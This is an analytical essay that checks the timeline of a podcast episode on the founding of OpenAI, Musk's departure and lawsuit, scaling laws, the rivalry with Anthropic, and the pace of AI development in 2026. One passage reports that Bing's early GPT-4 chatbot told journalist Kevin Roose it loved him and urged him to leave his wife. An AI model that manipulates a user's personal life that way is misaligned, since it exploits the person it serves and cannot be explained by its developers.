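During those months OpenAI considered raising money by selling a cryptocurrency. The idea worried some of its safety staff, and Musk refused to support it. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, far more than anyone else. Within the hour Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." He saw two possible remedies: a major expansion of OpenAI or of AI work at Tesla.

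Karpathy then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using revenue from self-driving cars to pay for the research. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and Google could easily afford it. He argued that a laboratory that published its research but could not keep up might even make things worse, because Google would copy every advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded this with the comment that Tesla was the only path with any hope, and that even so the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

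OpenAI says its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk resigned as co-chair on 20 February 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%," and told its leaders to raise billions a year immediately or forget it. By then he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI worried him less than before, mostly because he had become fatalistic. He said he had tried for years to warn people and nobody had listened.

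### What the dates change

Episode 4 tells several of these events out of order:

| Event | Place in the episode | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's speech to the governors | Before he turns to building AI | July 2017, 19 months after OpenAI's launch |
| His recorded line that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes" | Before OpenAI's founding | March 2018, after he left its board |
| "Certain failure" email | After AlphaGo's victory, before the control dispute | 31 January 2018, four months after the dispute |
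| "Final straw" email | Shortly before he quits | 20 September 2017, five months before he quit |

Musk's speech to the governors matters most. Warner says that Musk was racing to build the technology himself "not long after" this warning. But when Musk asked the governors to regulate AI, he was already funding OpenAI, which aimed to build AGI, and two days earlier he had been discussing whether to turn it into a business. The governors' indifference therefore can't have led him to found it. Warner acknowledges in his newsletter that Musk was funding OpenAI at the time, but still treats that indifference as a clue to how the world got here. He also puts the "nukes" line in this speech, though Musk said it at the South by Southwest festival in Austin.

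This weakens the version of the podcast's argument in which people built AI because their warnings had failed. Altman's June 2015 plan weakens it further. He was working on a public letter calling for regulation but proposed to release it only once the laboratory was under way, with a message beginning "now that we are doing this," so for him, at least, the laboratory came first. The broader thesis still holds, because Musk's warnings did begin in 2014 and Altman's May 2015 email also supports it.

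By moving the "certain failure" email, the episode changes the apparent cause of the fight over control. In its version, defeat by DeepMind makes Musk desperate, and his desperation leads to the fight. The fight actually came just after OpenAI's biggest success, when its founders had begun to think they might really build AGI. They told Musk so, adding that the idea had seemed so hubristic that they had not seriously considered "the implications of success."

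### Fear, rivalry and control

The founders said they created OpenAI because they feared AGI. Their private emails support this, but they are mostly about the fear that one company or person would control AI. Musk wrote in April 2016 that he and the others had created OpenAI to prevent that. The danger that nobody would be able to control the AI itself comes up much less. It appears in Sutskever's argument about openness and in Altman's proposed rule that the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. It also appears in a January 2018 message from Brockman to Musk, which said, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." But Brockman was not only expressing fear, since he put that line under the heading "Moral high ground," which he called OpenAI's biggest tool.

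Musk's emails often show rivalry with DeepMind. In February 2016, more than two weeks before the match in Seoul, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." He wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped." This rivalry is hard to separate from his fear of monopoly, since the monopolist he feared was always a particular competitor. One comment under the LessWrong collection argues that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and think they can do it better than anyone else, so Musk would have objected to whoever was ahead. That is speculation, but it is consistent with the emails, which show no sign that Musk or Altman seriously considered joining an existing laboratory to make it safer.

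A desire for control explains Musk's actions in 2017 better than his actions in 2015. At the founding, he accepted a shared board and didn't ask for a majority. He asked for one when OpenAI was about to become a company with shares and its prospects had improved. This doesn't prove that his earlier fear of an AGI dictatorship was feigned, because someone who was terrified of one and trusted himself more than other people would also want to be in charge. But Sutskever and Brockman saw that Musk's case against Hassabis applied equally well to Musk.

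On this evidence, fear that Google would control AGI best explains why OpenAI was founded, though personal rivalry also played a considerable part. The evidence for this fear as a motive is stronger for Musk than for Altman, whose reasons puzzled even his co-founders after two years of working with him.

### The lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by adding a for-profit arm. He sought an order making OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI replied that he had wanted a for-profit himself and left when he couldn't run it. The emails support much of this, but they also help Musk's case, because they show that in September 2017 he told the others either to leave or to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

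The court never decided which account was right. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The cut-off dates for the three claims ran from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Altman had sent Musk a draft announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019, and Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new arm. He didn't call the change a "bait and switch" until October 2022, in a text message about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation.

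Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. DW (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact. In June 2026 another judge dismissed a separate suit by Musk's company xAI, which accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of December 2026, the May judgment against Musk appears to stand, as no appeal ruling overturning it has been reported.

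## From language models to ChatGPT and the wider race, 2018 to 2026

In episode 4 of The Last Invention, Musk's departure ends up helping OpenAI. Hagey says the laboratory turned from games to language only after he left. In 2018 a researcher working on something quite different had a breakthrough with a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. Karpathy said OpenAI began by trying to "copy paste" DeepMind, which ended up having to copy OpenAI.

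The dates only partly support this. The researcher was Alec Radford, and OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, four months after Musk resigned. But Radford and Sutskever had already published a paper on a language model in April 2017, while Musk was still co-chair. They trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one of its units had learned to track whether a review was favorable, although nobody had labeled the reviews. OpenAI also kept working on games after Musk left, and its Dota 2 program beat the world champions in April 2019. His exit probably made it easier to change direction, but both lines of work began before he left and continued afterward.

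OpenAI also believed in huge computers before he left. Warner quotes an email that Sutskever sent Musk in July 2017, less than a week before the governors' meeting, advising him to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." But OpenAI still lacked a broadly useful kind of program that reliably got better with more hardware.

### Scaling laws

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the network's connections to make the token that actually followed more likely. People write about almost everything, so a network that predicts text well has to pick up grammar, many facts and some ability to follow an argument. DeepMind had to train a new network for each Atari game, but a single large language model could translate, summarize and answer questions.

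The podcast credits Amodei with seeing that such models would improve simply by being made bigger. He had worked on an early version of the idea at the Chinese internet company Baidu, when most researchers thought progress needed a clever new algorithm. At OpenAI he became vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the introduction in Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

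The best early evidence for the idea came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Amodei was one of the ten authors and guided the project. They trained models with as few as 768 parameters (adjustable connection strengths) and as many as 1.5 billion, and recorded the loss of each, a measure of its prediction error. The loss on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a model that was certain and right would score zero. With enough text and training, the average loss L depended on the number of parameters N, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position:

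L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which means the model typically assigns the right token a probability of 10 percent. Making the model ten times as large multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. This 16 percent reduction brings the loss to about 1.93 and raises the typical probability to a little over 14 percent. Each further tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by another 16 percent, so halving the loss takes a model roughly 9,000 times as large.

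Data and compute followed the same pattern. Ten times as much text lowered the loss by about 20 percent, and ten times as much compute, used efficiently, lowered it by about 11 percent. A model eight times as large needed only about five times as much text, so Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make models larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice led to models such as GPT-3. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. DeepMind researchers corrected the advice in 2022, when they found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

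These returns are poor but predictable, and their predictability mattered more for the race. A laboratory could estimate how well a very expensive model would predict text before paying to train it, and could show investors the curve. The findings also favored whoever could buy the most chips.

The podcast presents bigger models as smarter ones, which goes further than the evidence did. Nobody could use the formula to work out how low a model's loss had to be before the model could write a working program, let alone become an AGI. Kaplan and colleagues did find that changing the depth and width of a network of a given size barely affected its loss, but they were mainly studying Transformers, so the case for size still depended on a clever new architecture. Researchers at Google, the company OpenAI was trying to beat, had published that architecture in 2017.

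### Microsoft, 10,000 GPUs and the text

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor and built supercomputers for it. Altman had proposed OpenAI as a rival to Google, but it now depended on another of the world's largest technology companies, mostly because of the cost of computing.

In the podcast's account, Amodei then proposed to OpenAI's leaders that they use 10,000 GPUs for the next model. DeepMind's Atari demonstration had used one GPU. A few dozen would have been a lot for MIT or Stanford, and some graduate students in India were sharing a single chip. The number is sound, since Microsoft announced a machine of that size for OpenAI in May 2020. But the claim that "no one had ever thought about that before" is an exaggeration, because Sutskever had asked for 5,000 GPUs in 2017, although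 not necessarily for one model.

Some people at OpenAI doubted that it was possible. Others objected that if AI might go badly, the laboratory should scale up gradually rather than in one dramatic step. Amodei answered that OpenAI should move fast to get ahead, then use its lead to make the technology safe before worse people had it. Altman liked the plan because, as one interviewee puts it, his whole career had been about adding zeros to things. Sutskever thought that scaling might bring terrifying results as well as wonderful ones, but that OpenAI shouldn't be afraid of it. This is the podcast's most concrete example of its thesis, because the worried person argues for speed against colleagues who want to go slower for the sake of safety. But the evidence is a secondhand account of a private discussion, with no document like the emails of 2015 and 2017 to support it.

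A larger model also needed more text. Mills describes OpenAI's staff adding Reddit, Wikipedia, copyrighted books that researchers in Toronto had scraped, journals, news articles and YouTube transcripts, believing it was better to ask forgiveness than permission. He says that much of this is still an allegation, and The New York Times is among those suing. The published record describes a more selective process, at least for the early data. Kaplan and colleagues used web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three as a rough sign that people found them worthwhile. The result was 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens. The oldest part of the collection consisted of links up to December 2017, so OpenAI was seeking large amounts of text before it had Microsoft's supercomputers, although the order of the episode suggests otherwise.

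### The case for building in order to make safe

Roose says he has asked Amodei how someone so afraid of powerful models can also want to build them. Amodei answered that nobody can learn about the dangers of powerful systems by studying weak ones, any more than a mechanic can learn about a Formula One car from a ten-year-old Honda Civic. Sun adds that people will use the best model to decide who gets a loan, to plan cities and perhaps to direct armies, so a safe but second-rate model will go unused while an unsafe one runs everything. The podcast also attributes to him the view that someone is bound to build the technology, whether an authoritarian government, a careless company or a terrorist group.

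The Formula One argument shows that safety researchers need access to powerful models, but not that they need to own the company or build the models first. Amodei himself now wants AI companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The argument about influence does require a laboratory to reach the front and stay there, which makes slowing down very hard. The point about terrorists is weak because they were never going to buy 10,000 GPUs.

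The plan to use a lead for safety has held up worst. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei writing in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A few months is not much time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years, and a company loses its lead by using it for safety work.

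The opposing view in the episode comes from a speaker, probably Leahy, who blames Amodei and the other worried founders for starting the race and adds that "they're still doing it." The charge does not depend on their sincerity, because even a sincere founder hires and trains people who may open another laboratory. Amodei's best reply, which nobody can test, is that the other competitors would have entered the race anyway.

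His own essays match much of the podcast's account. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable." In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer was to make safety something companies compete on, which he calls a "race to the top."

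But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he joined the field out of hope rather than fear. He had started out as a biologist, and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medicine. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He says he came to see the risks soon after joining, and then faced the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the chance of disaster depended on how people built the technology. A chief executive writing twelve years later has an incentive to tell the story this way. But he co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, before he had a company to defend, so at least his concern about the risks is old. If the rest of his account is also true, he was hopeful about AI before fear shaped his work on it, which makes him more like Hassabis than the podcast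 suggests.

### Anthropic and ChatGPT

Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 with several colleagues, and they started Anthropic almost at once. The official reason was a disagreement over how much weight to give safety. Roose says they also left because of personal quarrels, disputes over particular decisions and unease at how commercial OpenAI had become after the Microsoft deal. He is keeping some of the details for his book. Mills wonders what Amodei saw that scared him, but nobody in the episode offers evidence that there was any one such thing.

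The podcast describes those who left as members of the safety team, which leaves out their work on scaling. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, four of the ten people behind the scaling-laws paper, all co-founded Anthropic, a new competitor, so OpenAI lost some of the people who best understood how to make models bigger. Anthropic fits the podcast's thesis better than any other company in the story, because its founders feared AI, thought a rival was handling it badly and responded by building it themselves.

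According to the podcast, OpenAI released ChatGPT earlier than planned because of competition from Anthropic. OpenAI had meant to wait for GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 still made things up in ways its developers did not understand. Then a rumor spread inside the company that Anthropic had a chatbot and might release it soon. OpenAI's executives believed that whoever came first would take most of the market, and they did not want to look like copycats. On 30 November 2022 they released GPT-3.5 with a chat window as a "low key research preview." Staff bet on how many people would use it in the first weekend. The highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI prepared its servers for that many, but ChatGPT passed a million users within a week.

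Hao and Hagey, the podcast's main sources here, were not at OpenAI, but other reporting partly supports their account. Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives feared a rival would upstage them with a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. Another reason he gave for an early release was that it would bring in feedback that could improve the next model. The rumor also had some basis, since Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. So the rumor probably hastened the release, but it was not the only reason for it.

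This fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top, because Anthropic showed restraint and OpenAI, which could not count on it, released its own chatbot anyway. Google then declared an internal "code red," and in February 2023 Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Within days, Bing's chatbot wrote to Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft could not explain why when he asked.

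### Altman before the Senate

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He agreed with nearly everything the senators proposed, including independent laboratories that would publish scorecards, and one senator asked whether he would like to run the regulator. According to Hagey, Altman had prepared for the hearing by briefing many lawmakers in private. None of the broad rules he supported became law.

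Two years later, in May 2025, Altman testified again, before a different Senate committee that mostly wanted to know how to beat China. He said that some policy was good but that it could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this as he "learned more about how the world works." He said America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time" and asked for investment in infrastructure.

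The cynical explanation is that OpenAI welcomed regulation when it seemed likely to burden smaller rivals, then became less supportive once it seemed likely to happen. The change also suited Congress, which had lost interest in restraint, and Altman may have changed his mind. His testimony doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is consistent with his June 2015 plan to call for regulation only after the laboratory was under way. He never made building the technology conditional on the government acting first, whatever he thought about the danger.

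### The race in 2026

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit, now a foundation, then owned about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent, but the foundation kept the power to appoint the board. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, joined the stock market in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Both companies now have shareholders to satisfy, although their founders worried about commercial pressure.

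Many of the people building AI say competition keeps them from slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research may soon be automated and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. The signatories said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the work. METR, an organization that tests AI models, has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this as a reason to expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace the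 best human AI researchers in 2027.

Amodei's September essay called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Karpf (2026) is more critical in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race, had just been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf doesn't think such a company should decide the pace. He also rejects the premise that runs through the podcast, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable."

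In the sequel on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

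Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the postponement to achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Six weeks shrink to a few days because the company's other research carries on in the meantime. The waiting periods do more, provided that companies keep to them throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also worked out what they would mean for superintelligence:

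| Expected delay to | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of estimates don't independently confirm each other. Both are highly uncertain, but they would have to be far off for these measures to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

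The delay is evidence both for and against the podcast's thesis. A company whose leaders cared only about winning would not give up six weeks and reassign 100 people just after joining the stock market, unless it expected the publicity to be worth more. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Altman made a similar argument about Google in May 2015. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

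Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. But if China refused and seemed determined to race, he would start building again, as slowly as he could without losing.
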